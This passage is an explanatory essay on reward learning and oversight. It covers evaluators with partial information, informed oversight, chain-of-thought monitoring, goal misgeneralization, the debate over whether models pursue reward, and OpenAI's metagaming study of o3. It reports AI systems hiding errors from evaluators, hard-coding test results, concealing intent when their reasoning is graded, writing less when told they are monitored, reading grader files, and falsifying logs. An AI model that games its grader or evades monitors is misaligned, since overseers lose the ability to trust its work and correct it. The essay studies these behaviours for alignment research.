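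### When feedback cannot recover the true return

A natural fix is to give the training procedure a model of what the evaluator observes and believes, so that it can infer the true return from the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues show that this works only sometimes.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the command would have discarded errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, their choices reveal only the average of the two returns. Both returns are actually 11, but the evaluator would make the same choices if success were worth 1 with normal logging and 21 with errors discarded. Under those alternative values, normal logging earns −1.5 on average and discarding errors earns 8, so a policy trained on them would learn to hide errors. Even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the evaluator, the training procedure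 can't determine which values are right.

In general, the feedback leaves undetermined everything in

ker B ∩ im Γ

Here Γ turns rewards for individual states into returns for whole episodes, and im Γ is the set of returns it can produce. The set ker B consists of the changes to the returns that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs. If only zero belongs to both sets, the choices determine the true return up to a constant.

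This happens in the paper's second example, where an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. Other comparisons, between logs that have only one explanation, show that stopping after Python is worth 1. If the evaluator values the silent log at 3.5 and thinks success and stopping are equally likely explanations for it, then success must be worth 6.

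Lang and colleagues tested this correction with simulated evaluators in four settings where ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy. The corrected method found the optimal policy in three. In one of those three, the feedback did not determine the return, and they attributed the success to luck.

The correction is harder with real evaluators because their beliefs differ and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter for reward. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided the feedback would determine the return if the assumed beliefs were correct.

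### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more general version of the problem under the name *informed oversight*. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it with two agents, a strong overseer B and a weaker agent A. A produces an output y and receives the reward B(y), but B cares about the real value of y, U(y). B wants rewards that give A an incentive to maximize U(y).

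This works if B(y) is an *efficient estimate* of U(y) relative to A. The overseer's estimate can be wrong, but A must not be able to predict which outputs the overseer will overrate. An agent that discards error messages can predict this easily, since at 50% suspicion every hidden failure scores 3 points more than it should.

The overseer can fail this condition even though it is smarter than the agent. Suppose the agent writes a program that misbehaves on a single twelve-digit input. The agent knows the input because it chose it, but the overseer has to search for it. Greater intelligence helps with that search, but the overseer may still have to test up to a trillion inputs.

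Giving the overseer all the agent's observations may not be enough either. Two people can watch the same network traffic, and only one may recognise the start of an attack. An engineer could therefore complete the whole checklist and give the grader every file and tool output, yet the grader could still miss something the policy understands.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, addresses this gap. As Lang and colleagues summarise it, people who have only partial observations need to be able to ask the AI system what it knows about the state. "Latent" knowledge is information that a network represents internally but doesn't output. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

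Suppose engineers train a *reporter*, a network that reads the installing agent's internal state and answers the question "did CUDA fail?" People label the training examples, but they can confidently label only the episodes whose logs show what happened. One possible reporter translates the agent's internal information into an answer, while another predicts what a person would conclude from the log. Both answer every labelled example correctly, so they get the same training loss. They differ on drivers-only logs, which are the cases the engineers built the reporter to handle. The labels don't determine which reporter is learned, for much the same reason that feedback doesn't determine the true return.

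Engineers could add examples where they have a complete record of the machine but hide it from the labelled log. This would penalise the second reporter on those examples, but engineers still wouldn't know what the reporter does when nobody can obtain a complete record. A translation into human concepts may also be hard to define if the network represents the world in very different terms.

### Audits, explanations and monitors

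The simplest remedy is to show the evaluator more. Full records take many resources to collect, so Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few of them with many partial ones that take fewer. In the CUDA example at 50% suspicion, suppose evaluators receive the full record of a random fraction q of episodes and score those correctly. A hidden failure earns −2 − 3q on average, compared with −4 for a logged one, so the policy scores better by hiding failures whenever q is below two thirds.

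A harsher penalty reduces the number of audits needed. If a hidden failure found in an audit scores −50, hiding is no longer worthwhile once audits cover about one episode in 24. The audits must be unpredictable, because a policy that could recognise audited episodes could behave well in those and hide errors in the rest. A large penalty also makes mistaken accusations more damaging, which would push the policy towards the kind of overjustification that suspicion causes.

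Another proposal, which Saunders attributes to Christiano in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is to have the agent choose both an action and an explanation. Its reward is the overseer's evaluation plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders objects that the two parts conflict whenever a good explanation lowers the evaluation of the action. An honest account of a hidden CUDA failure lowers the evaluation from −2 to −5, so the bonus for explaining it has to exceed 3. The overseer must also be able to tell when an explanation has left something out, which brings back the original problem.

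Developers can read the reasoning that some language models write before they answer. This *chain of thought* often contains information that the final answer omits. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that agents found more complex and harder-to-detect ways to game their rewards as reinforcement learning scaled up. It presents reading the chain of thought as a promising way to catch this behavior, since people can't manually check actions that keep getting longer and more complicated.

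OpenAI now routinely monitors models' reasoning and actions for unsafe behaviour. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these monitors and says that the company evaluates during training how well they work. Monitoring is easier when a model writes down its intention to cheat.

### Why developers keep the reasoning from the grader

OpenAI recommends against giving the grader the model's reasoning, even if it contains such useful information. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company published guidelines on September 29, 2026 under which automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists this item as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought". The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. They are part of OpenAI's work towards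 *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks.

Grading a model's reasoning changes what the model writes in it. Suppose a model can attempt a coding task honestly and pass 40% of the time, or cheat by writing the expected test results into its code and pass every time. A grader that receives only the code and the test results gives honest attempts an average of 0.4 and cheating 1, whether or not the reasoning mentions the cheating. If the grader also reads the reasoning and gives 0 whenever it mentions cheating, honest attempts still average 0.4 and cheating that goes unmentioned still earns 1. Training then favours cheating without mentioning it, which a monitor that reads the reasoning can no longer catch.

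OpenAI found something similar in its experiments. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the company says that directly optimising the chain of thought may improve performance in the short run, but doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent. It therefore recommends against applying strong optimisation pressure to the reasoning of frontier models.

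The drawback of withholding the reasoning is that the grader will reward some behaviour it could otherwise have recognised as bad. In the coding example, cheating still earns 1. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning also gets full marks, as does a plausible financial figure that the model invented. The developer has deliberately created one of the gaps on the checklist to keep the reasoning useful to a separate monitor.

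If the developer lowers the reward for flagged episodes, the monitor becomes a grader. Discarding those episodes before the update has a similar but weaker effect, because training still reinforces silent cheating but not open cheating. Repairing the tests so that cheating fails is safer because it removes the reward for both.

### Accidental exposure and spillover

Developers have found it hard to consistently keep a model's reasoning away from graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that went unnoticed for a long time and exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

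OpenAI found similar mistakes when it built a system to scan its past training runs. It argued that the mistakes had probably done little harm, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but points out that these measurements could miss a small but dangerous effect.

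The review describes a hypothetical case in which a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes and the grader penalizes only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, so the penalty would fall on about 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The penalties would be far too rare to show up in average rewards, but training runs are so large that they might still teach the model not to mention those goals. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the exposure had suppressed concerning statements of this kind.

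Withholding the reasoning from the grader also doesn't protect it completely. The reviewer notes that reinforcement learning on outputs alone has been observed to change the chain of thought, an effect called spillover, and that later models may inherit unreliable reasoning by training on earlier models' outputs. The reviewer thinks either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

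Evidence on how far this has gone is mixed. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time didn't appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability, and that asking a model follow-up questions could improve it. But more recently, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of tests on reasoning chains of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests don't establish what caused the increase. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and some of its successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls, with no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

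## Judging what a policy can learn about a reward it never receives

A policy with no reward input still gets some information about its reward, because the training procedure uses the reward to change the policy's parameters. This happens in every system that trains on reward, but it conveys little information, and the amount is easy to calculate for a pass-or-fail grader.

### How much one reward can convey

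A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An unlikely answer conveys more than a bit, and an expected one conveys less. If the policy passes with probability p, a pass conveys log₂(1/p) bits, and the average over passes and failures is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode |
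|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 |

At a 50% pass rate, each episode's reward provides 1 bit of information, the highest average possible for a pass-or-fail reward. At 1%, the average is about 0.08 bits, because 99 episodes in 100 end in an expected failure. These are upper limits on what the policy can learn from the reward, since the update may not preserve all of this information.

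*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) makes a similar estimate. In supervised learning, where the training data gives the right next token at every position, the information grows with the number of tokens. A policy-gradient algorithm gets a roughly constant amount per episode, through the advantage. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* puts this amount at about 1 bit. That matches the formula at a 50% pass rate, but is about twelve times too high at 1%.

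The estimate helps explain a result with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Thinking Machines thought it wasteful to use a terabit of weights to store what a model learns from a megabit of data, and found that LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning on maths problems, even at its smallest setting. We would expect this if the rewards carried little information, but it could also mean that the model could already nearly solve the problems.

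*sft v rl* (2025) collects some objections to the estimate. Rishabh Agarwal argues that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. This matches the table, which gives 19.9 bits for the first and 3.3 for the second. It also matches GRPO, where one success among 64 responses gets an advantage of 7.9, while a success in a group that is half successes gets 1. But such rare successes still add up to a tiny average number of bits per episode. Susan Zhang objects that the limit comes from giving a single reward at the end. Rewards for intermediate steps, like those *DeepSeekMath* tried, can convey more as the response gets longer.

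Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, provides far more information than reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of storage capacity for each token of its training data. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reinforcement learning episode can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in one binary reward. That reward carries at most one bit, so an episode of 100,000 tokens provides at most 0.00001 bits per token, 300,000 times less than the GPT-4 figure. The comparison is rough because storage capacity is not the same as information learned. Some people conclude from such figures that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviour the pretrained model already has.

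Even so, a few bits of information can be enough to choose between hypotheses that a model can already represent. Ten bits can single out one hypothesis from 1,024. If a pretrained model can already represent a thousand ways someone might score its work, a modest number of well-chosen episodes could favour behaviour that fits one of them. A network that starts from random parameters would first have to develop the hypothesis.

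### Behaviour the policy never tries

The update depends only on the rewards of actions the policy has taken. Suppose a policy chooses between going left, going right and pressing a hidden button, each with probability 1/3. It goes right and receives an advantage of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the softmax update from the bandit example raises the preference for going right by 0.033 and lowers the other two preferences by 0.017 each.

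Pressing the button therefore becomes less likely even though the policy has never pressed it. This update would be the same if pressing it earned a reward of 100. Until the policy presses the button, training cannot distinguish a reward function that rewards pressing it from one that doesn't.

A neural network may behave sensibly in a situation it has never encountered, because the same parameters control its behaviour there and elsewhere. A coding model rewarded in training for exploiting one carelessly written test may later exploit a different one. Whether it does depends on how the network generalises, since training has never scored the new behaviour.

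The same limit applies to errors in the grader, so what a policy learns about its grader depends partly on what it was already likely to try. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with unreliable graders, notes that a policy too weak to produce the response that triggers an error can't learn to exploit it. Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning such exploits even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

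### Training on random rewards

Researchers have also trained language models on rewards that contain no information about the task. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that most of the Qwen gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

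The result is surprising because a coin toss is equally likely to reward any response. Subtracting the group average makes the expected advantage 0 for every response, so the basic policy-gradient update is zero on average. Something else must have pushed the model towards right answers.

One possible cause is PPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability, which GRPO also uses. If the cap is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.01 stops rising at 0.012, but the cap for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so it has no effect. This might favour habits the model already has, which for Qwen include writing out its reasoning as code.

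Memorisation is another possible explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%, so Qwen had probably seen many of them before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on random rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data doesn't overlap with Qwen's. It finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens.

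In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, which reduces the role of memorised answers. They also proved that independent coin tosses carry no information about correctness. Replaying the same random draws with a different answer key would leave every response and update unchanged.

To find out what the starting model contributes, they compared two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on a more carefully chosen mix of data. Both copies trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. The table shows the average accuracy gain over 16 runs, in percentage points.

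| Model that wrote the responses | Gain of the earlier copy | Gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later copy | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later copy gained more in both rows, so the difference must come from the model rather than lucky rewards. The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%.

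Picking the best run requires the answer key, so the average change is a fairer measure of what random rewards do. Across twelve saved copies from the later stage of training, it ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

Better performance after training therefore doesn't show that a policy has learned what its grader rewards. In these runs, the reward didn't depend on what the policy did, but some policies still improved a great deal.

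### CoinRun

Even an accurate reward may not settle what the policy has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else is rewarded. They used PPO to train a network on many randomly generated levels, giving it the screen image but not its reward as input.

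In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. The rewards contained no information about which of the two the policy had learned. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the policy generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles well. They call this *goal misgeneralization*: a policy stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

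They then trained other policies with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem, and higher percentages reduced it further. In those levels, the training procedure received different rewards depending on which of the two goals the policy pursued.

A policy that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. In a 2023 repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained policy got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose randomly among moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference could easily come from the trained policy avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, the trained policy kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

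Giving the policy its reward as an input would not have helped here, because the first nonzero reward arrives when the policy touches the coin, and the episode ends at that moment.

Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, whose only function was to predict reward, had also learned to assign value to a location instead of the coin. A component can predict reward accurately throughout training without representing what causes it.

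CoinRun is an extreme case because the two goals never differed in training. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. The corner was therefore an imperfect guide to the cheese, but the policy still relied on location unless the region was quite large. So a policy may not learn the right goal even when the rewards contain the information that distinguishes it from the wrong one.

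Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found something similar in a grid where apples earn reward and shields earn none but protect against monsters. A policy trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting too many shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone.

### A policy that received its reward and ignored it

Shah and colleagues also describe a policy that did receive its reward. It controlled a character in a 3D world, who had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. Each correct visit earned +1 and each wrong one −1. In training, another character, controlled by a program that knew the order, often showed the way. The policy learned to follow this guide and to remember the route after the guide disappeared.

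At test time, they replaced the guide with one that took a wrong route. The policy kept following it, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could in principle have detected the penalties and tried other orders.

Shah and colleagues state that past reward was part of the policy's observation. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced this agent, describes a sensor that reports objects, distances and colours, but doesn't mention reward in its description of the sensors. One of the paper's experiments does support the claim, though. After enough training in a small, simple world, the agent learned to find the right order on its own by testing different orders and then repeating the correct one. Colours and distances don't reveal which order is correct, so it is hard to see how the agent could have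 done this without some feedback about its reward.

The stay-or-switch policy in the bandit example used its reward because it had no other clue about which arm was good. Here the guide was a better clue than the reward, since it was always right in training and showed the route before the policy made any mistakes. A policy that had learned to follow the guide would rarely have been penalized and would rarely have earned more by leaving it. As a remedy, Shah and colleagues mention training with a wider range of guides, so that following blindly sometimes fails.

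This shows that access to the reward is not enough to make a policy pursue it. Whether access is necessary is a separate question.

### Does pursuing a reward require access to it?

Mikulik's 2019 argument that it does can be set out in four steps:

1. A policy's choice of action depends only on its inputs, memory and parameters.
2. In the standard set-up, the reward signal is not among them. The training procedure uses it to change the policy between actions.
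3. Nothing can pursue something to which it has no direct access.
4. The reward is therefore not the policy's objective. At best, the policy has an objective that accurately represents the reward.

The first two steps are correct for the systems Mikulik had in mind, although the Decision Transformer and policies with a reward input are exceptions to the second. The third step is weak, because a person can pursue a goal without observing it. A doctor can work towards a patient being alive in five years without finding out whether the patient survived, and someone can dig for treasure after reading about it in an old letter. Both act on an idea of the goal and beliefs about how to reach it.

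Acting on a representation of reward doesn't rule out pursuing the reward itself, since the doctor also acts on a representation of the patient's survival. If a defender answered that the policy would be pursuing only its representation, the same reasoning would apply to the doctor, and nobody could be said to pursue anything outside their own mind.

The defender would do better to ask what makes something a representation of *reward*. A frozen MuZero predicts reward according to the scoring it was trained on, even if the scoring has since changed. But suppose a language model reads in a file that the grader has stopped checking correctness and only counts words. If the model then writes longer answers because it expects them to score better, its behaviour follows the current reward, even though it has never received a reward as an input.

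Mikulik's more modest conclusion still holds. Training a policy on a reward doesn't guarantee that the policy has that reward as its objective, and CoinRun is a good example. But the argument doesn't establish that a policy without a reward input *can't* have that reward as its objective.

### A concept, a belief and a disposition

A policy can seek a reward it never receives only if it has a concept of the reward, beliefs about what raises it, and a disposition to act on those beliefs. These can come from different sources, as in the case of a coding model.

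| Requirement | Example | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of the reward | The model represents that something will score its code | Pretraining text about how people train AI systems |
| Beliefs about what raises it | It expects the scorer to run only the tests in one folder | The prompt, files, error messages, or patterns learned through updates |
| Disposition to act on them | It writes code to pass those tests because it expects them to decide its score | Updates that reinforced such choices, or text about AI systems that behave this way |

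A policy can have some of these without the others. A language model may be able to explain in detail how graders work and still write the code the user asked for. The policy that followed the wrong guide received direct evidence about its reward but lacked the disposition to act on it. The CoinRun network was trained only on a video game, and nothing it did suggests it had a concept of reward.

A policy can also earn high reward with none of the three, as the two-room table did, though it contained only three probabilities. Good scores in training are therefore weak evidence of reward-seeking. Cases where a policy's beliefs about its grader change while the task stays the same are more informative.

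People disagree most about the required disposition. A model can get a concept of reward from pretraining and pick up beliefs about its grader by reading, but neither explains why it would care about reward.

### Turner, Ringer and their critics

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training gives a policy no special reason to care about reward. Training selects for policies that get reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as the colour of the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes.

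Turner also asks why a policy would have any thoughts about reward that training could reinforce. Suppose a robot in a blue room earns reward for putting away rubbish. Early in training, "this will lead to reward" is no more natural a thought than "this will lead to the wall being blue". The robot is more likely to be thinking about rubbish when the reward arrives, so updates strengthen those thoughts.

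The robot may already care about tidy rooms by the time it understands that pressing a certain button produces reward. It could then foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying, which would give it a reason not to press it. This argument works only if the robot comes to care about tidiness first. Turner expects that intelligent agents may also come to care about reward, but only as a weaker, secondary motive.

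Ringer, who compared training to breeding dogs that sit, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. The argument is that the model never sees the reward, so any goal it learns will be something other than "get more reward". This is close to the third step of Mikulik's argument and has the same weakness.

A commenter asked whether Ringer's claim has to be true when the reward function is simple enough for a model to optimise it. Ringer gave the example of a model that is rewarded for each letter "e" in its output and learns to produce as many e's as possible. Ringer called this model an "e" maximiser, not a reward maximiser. By "reward function", Ringer meant the code that computes the reward, and a reward maximiser would try to make that code return a high number. The commenter meant the ranking of outputs that the code produces. The two agreed that the model does maximise reward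 under the commenter's definition.

If someone changed the code to count the letter "a" and told the model, a model that maximises e's would keep writing e's, while one that maximises the number the code returns would switch to a's.

Other critics pointed to systems that plan. A planner can compare imagined futures by the reward it expects in each, as MuZero does, so it is misleading to say that reward plays no part in its choices. Ringer granted that MuZero's search has a goal, but described that goal as finding plans that score highly by the system's own value function.

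Turner's 2023 note avoids this objection by limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients, which don't learn a separate model of the environment to plan with. This restricts the training algorithm but doesn't prevent the trained network from planning. PPO and GRPO are model-free, but a language model trained with them can write "the tests only check the first three cases" in its reasoning and choose its next step accordingly. The restriction therefore leaves the question open for the systems people now argue about most.

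### What counts as reward hacking

Language models often exploit flaws in their graders, for instance by writing the expected test results into their code, and many people took this as evidence against Turner's 2022 essay. In a later reply, Turner argues that "reward hacking" covers two things. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended solution that scores well. In *reward optimisation*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that computes it. Almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming, whereas the essay was about reward optimisation.

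A model that hard-codes test results could have learned a habit that worked in training, without considering reward. The distinction between such a habit and reward optimisation is harder to apply when a model picks an action because it expects the grader to score it highly, but doesn't tamper with the grader. Turner counts this as reward optimisation if the model does it for the sake of the reward, and admits that nobody knows how to test for that reliably. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" might mean only that it wants to do well, or might be imitating the way people write about AI.

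Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence that the training in that experiment rarely produced tampering, but it provides little evidence about models that seek reward without tampering.

Turner has also withdrawn one of the original arguments, which assumed that a policy would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so it may already have thoughts about reward that the first updates can reinforce. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly for this reason and partly because models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems chase reward.

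Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. To disprove the prediction, a trained system would have to choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward more than 70% of the time, in varied settings and without special training to do so. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal. This condition makes the prediction much harder to disprove. A model that consistently worked out what its grader wanted and supplied it, at the expense of the user's request, would not count against the prediction.

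### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) take more seriously the possibility that training produces policies that aim at reward. The basic reason is that a policy that follows the reward scores higher than one that follows the intended task wherever the two differ.

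Suppose a coding model trains on tasks whose tests are correct 95% of the time. In the other 5%, the tests contain a mistake, and only code that reproduces the mistake passes. A model that always writes correct code earns an average reward of 0.95, while one that works out what the tests will accept and writes that earns 1. Each faulty test therefore pushes training a little towards the second model.

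But the second model has to predict the tests as well as understand the task. If it misjudges them in one task in ten, its average reward is only 0.9, and training favours the model that writes correct code. Reward-seeking works only when the policy can predict its grader well enough, which is a reason to expect more of it in more capable models.

A model could also get a perfect score without any thought of reward. If all the faulty tests come from one badly written library, it could learn a special habit for that library and write correct code everywhere else. As with the coin and the right-hand wall, we can't tell from the rewards whether a model has learned this habit or predicts its grader. We can tell only if the faults keep changing, because a habit learned from one fault doesn't help with the next.

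Varied training tasks can therefore teach a policy either the intended goal or the pursuit of reward itself. The CoinRun policy learned to go for the coin when the coin's position varied, because only the coin always went with reward. When a language model trains on thousands of different tasks with thousands of imperfect graders, the only thing that always goes with reward may be the grader's approval. Turner's essay also acknowledges that a broad range of tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward in every task, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only in its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly suggests that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, in which "make the reward signal high" is one more goal that fits the training data.

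None of this shows that training will find such a policy. A commenter on Ringer's essay objected that training can fail to reach a high-scoring policy if all the policies similar to it score badly. Gradient descent needs a path on which each small step improves the score. Ringer agreed that "this policy would score well" and "training is likely to find this policy" are different claims, and that the second was very much an open question.

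A network that starts from random parameters would seem to need a lot of training to become reward-seeking, since it would have to develop a concept of its grader before it could gain anything from using it. A pretrained language model starts much closer because it can already reason about graders. If it does so in even one response in a hundred, and those responses score better, the updates can reinforce that reasoning.

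## Testing whether a language model acts on beliefs about its grader

A model can score well whether or not it seeks reward, so researchers change what it believes about its grader, keep the task the same, and compare the results. This is similar to altering a displayed reward, except that a belief is harder to change than a number in the input.

### Where a model's beliefs about its grader come from

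A model can form beliefs about its grader from pretraining text, task instructions, files it can read, and regularities across training tasks. It can learn from these regularities without reading any text about grading. For example, if thousands of coding tasks end with hidden tests, the training updates favour code that anticipates those tests.

Some clear examples of the influence of files and prompts come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied *checkpoints* of o3 (copies saved partway through training) from before the model had any safety training. In one case, the model's working directory contained a file, grader.py, that checked for a particular way of parsing strings. The model added code that parsed strings that way to its answer, although it had nothing to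 do with the task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes another case. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers hand-picked these examples, but in tests designed to reveal the behaviour, the checkpoints searched for the grader or read it in up to a third of samples.

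In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, then trained it further to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited biases that they had held out of the later training. No update had rewarded it for exploiting those, so it must have combined what it had read with a general tendency to produce what reward models score highly. The result shows that a model can act on beliefs about reward that it acquired by reading. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers trained that tendency deliberately.

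### Metagaming

The simplest way to look for a model's beliefs about its grader is to read its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of *metagaming*, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight "outside of the narrative of the scenario". For example, a model is metagaming if it wonders, while fixing a bug, whether hidden tests will run afterwards, even if there are none.

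The study followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training tasks included no alignment tests. This share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds.

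Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming. In a task called Log Falsification, an agent has recorded values above a required threshold and can falsify them to avoid penalties. Metagaming on this task increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

In one quiz, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about being evaluated became much more common over training in this version, but not in a second version, where scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment.

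The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work, so a search for "reward" or "grader" would miss some of this reasoning.

More metagaming didn't necessarily mean worse behaviour. In one task, the model could mislead a safety board about its survey answers. It considered a growing range of ideas about what was being rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. OpenAI says the reasons for these actions can't be read directly from the chain of thought.

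The next table compares the model at the end of this capabilities training with the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training.

| Task | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, before | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
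| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to report honestly for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI could not yet distinguish the two. Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

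### Is metagaming a coherent concept?

One critic of the study objects that "outside the narrative of the scenario" refers to the intentions of whoever wrote the prompt, but the model sees only the text. Suppose two people write the same coding prompt. The first regards grading as a separate matter, while the second wants the model to think about how its code will be assessed, as part of doing the job well. Reasoning about assessment would then be metagaming in response to the first person but not the second. A model that tries to work out which of them wrote the prompt is already reasoning about something outside the scenario.

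One of the study's authors agreed that the concept is loose but defended it by pointing to clear cases. For instance, a model may decide not to cheat on a capability test because a monitor might be watching, even though nothing in the task mentions one.

I think the objection weakens the individual percentages more than the trend. A judge that defined the scenario's boundaries differently could produce 40% where OpenAI reports 62%, but this wouldn't explain why the same measure rose during training.

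The critic also distinguishes reflexes from flexible pursuit of reward. Many models have verbal habits that probably pleased a grader in training. These habits are reflexes, because they persist even after a user explains that they are annoying and the model agrees. A model that pursued reward flexibly would change its approach when it learned that the grader wanted something else. The critic thinks that nearly all the faults people meet in everyday use are reflexes, and that flexible pursuit appears mainly in tasks that look likely to be graded.

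Some users who leave coding agents running unattended for hours report that the agents disable difficult tests or hard-code the expected results. The agents could be doing this by reflex or flexibly pursuing a good grade. Finding out which requires changing what the model believes about the grader.

### Grader awareness in newer models

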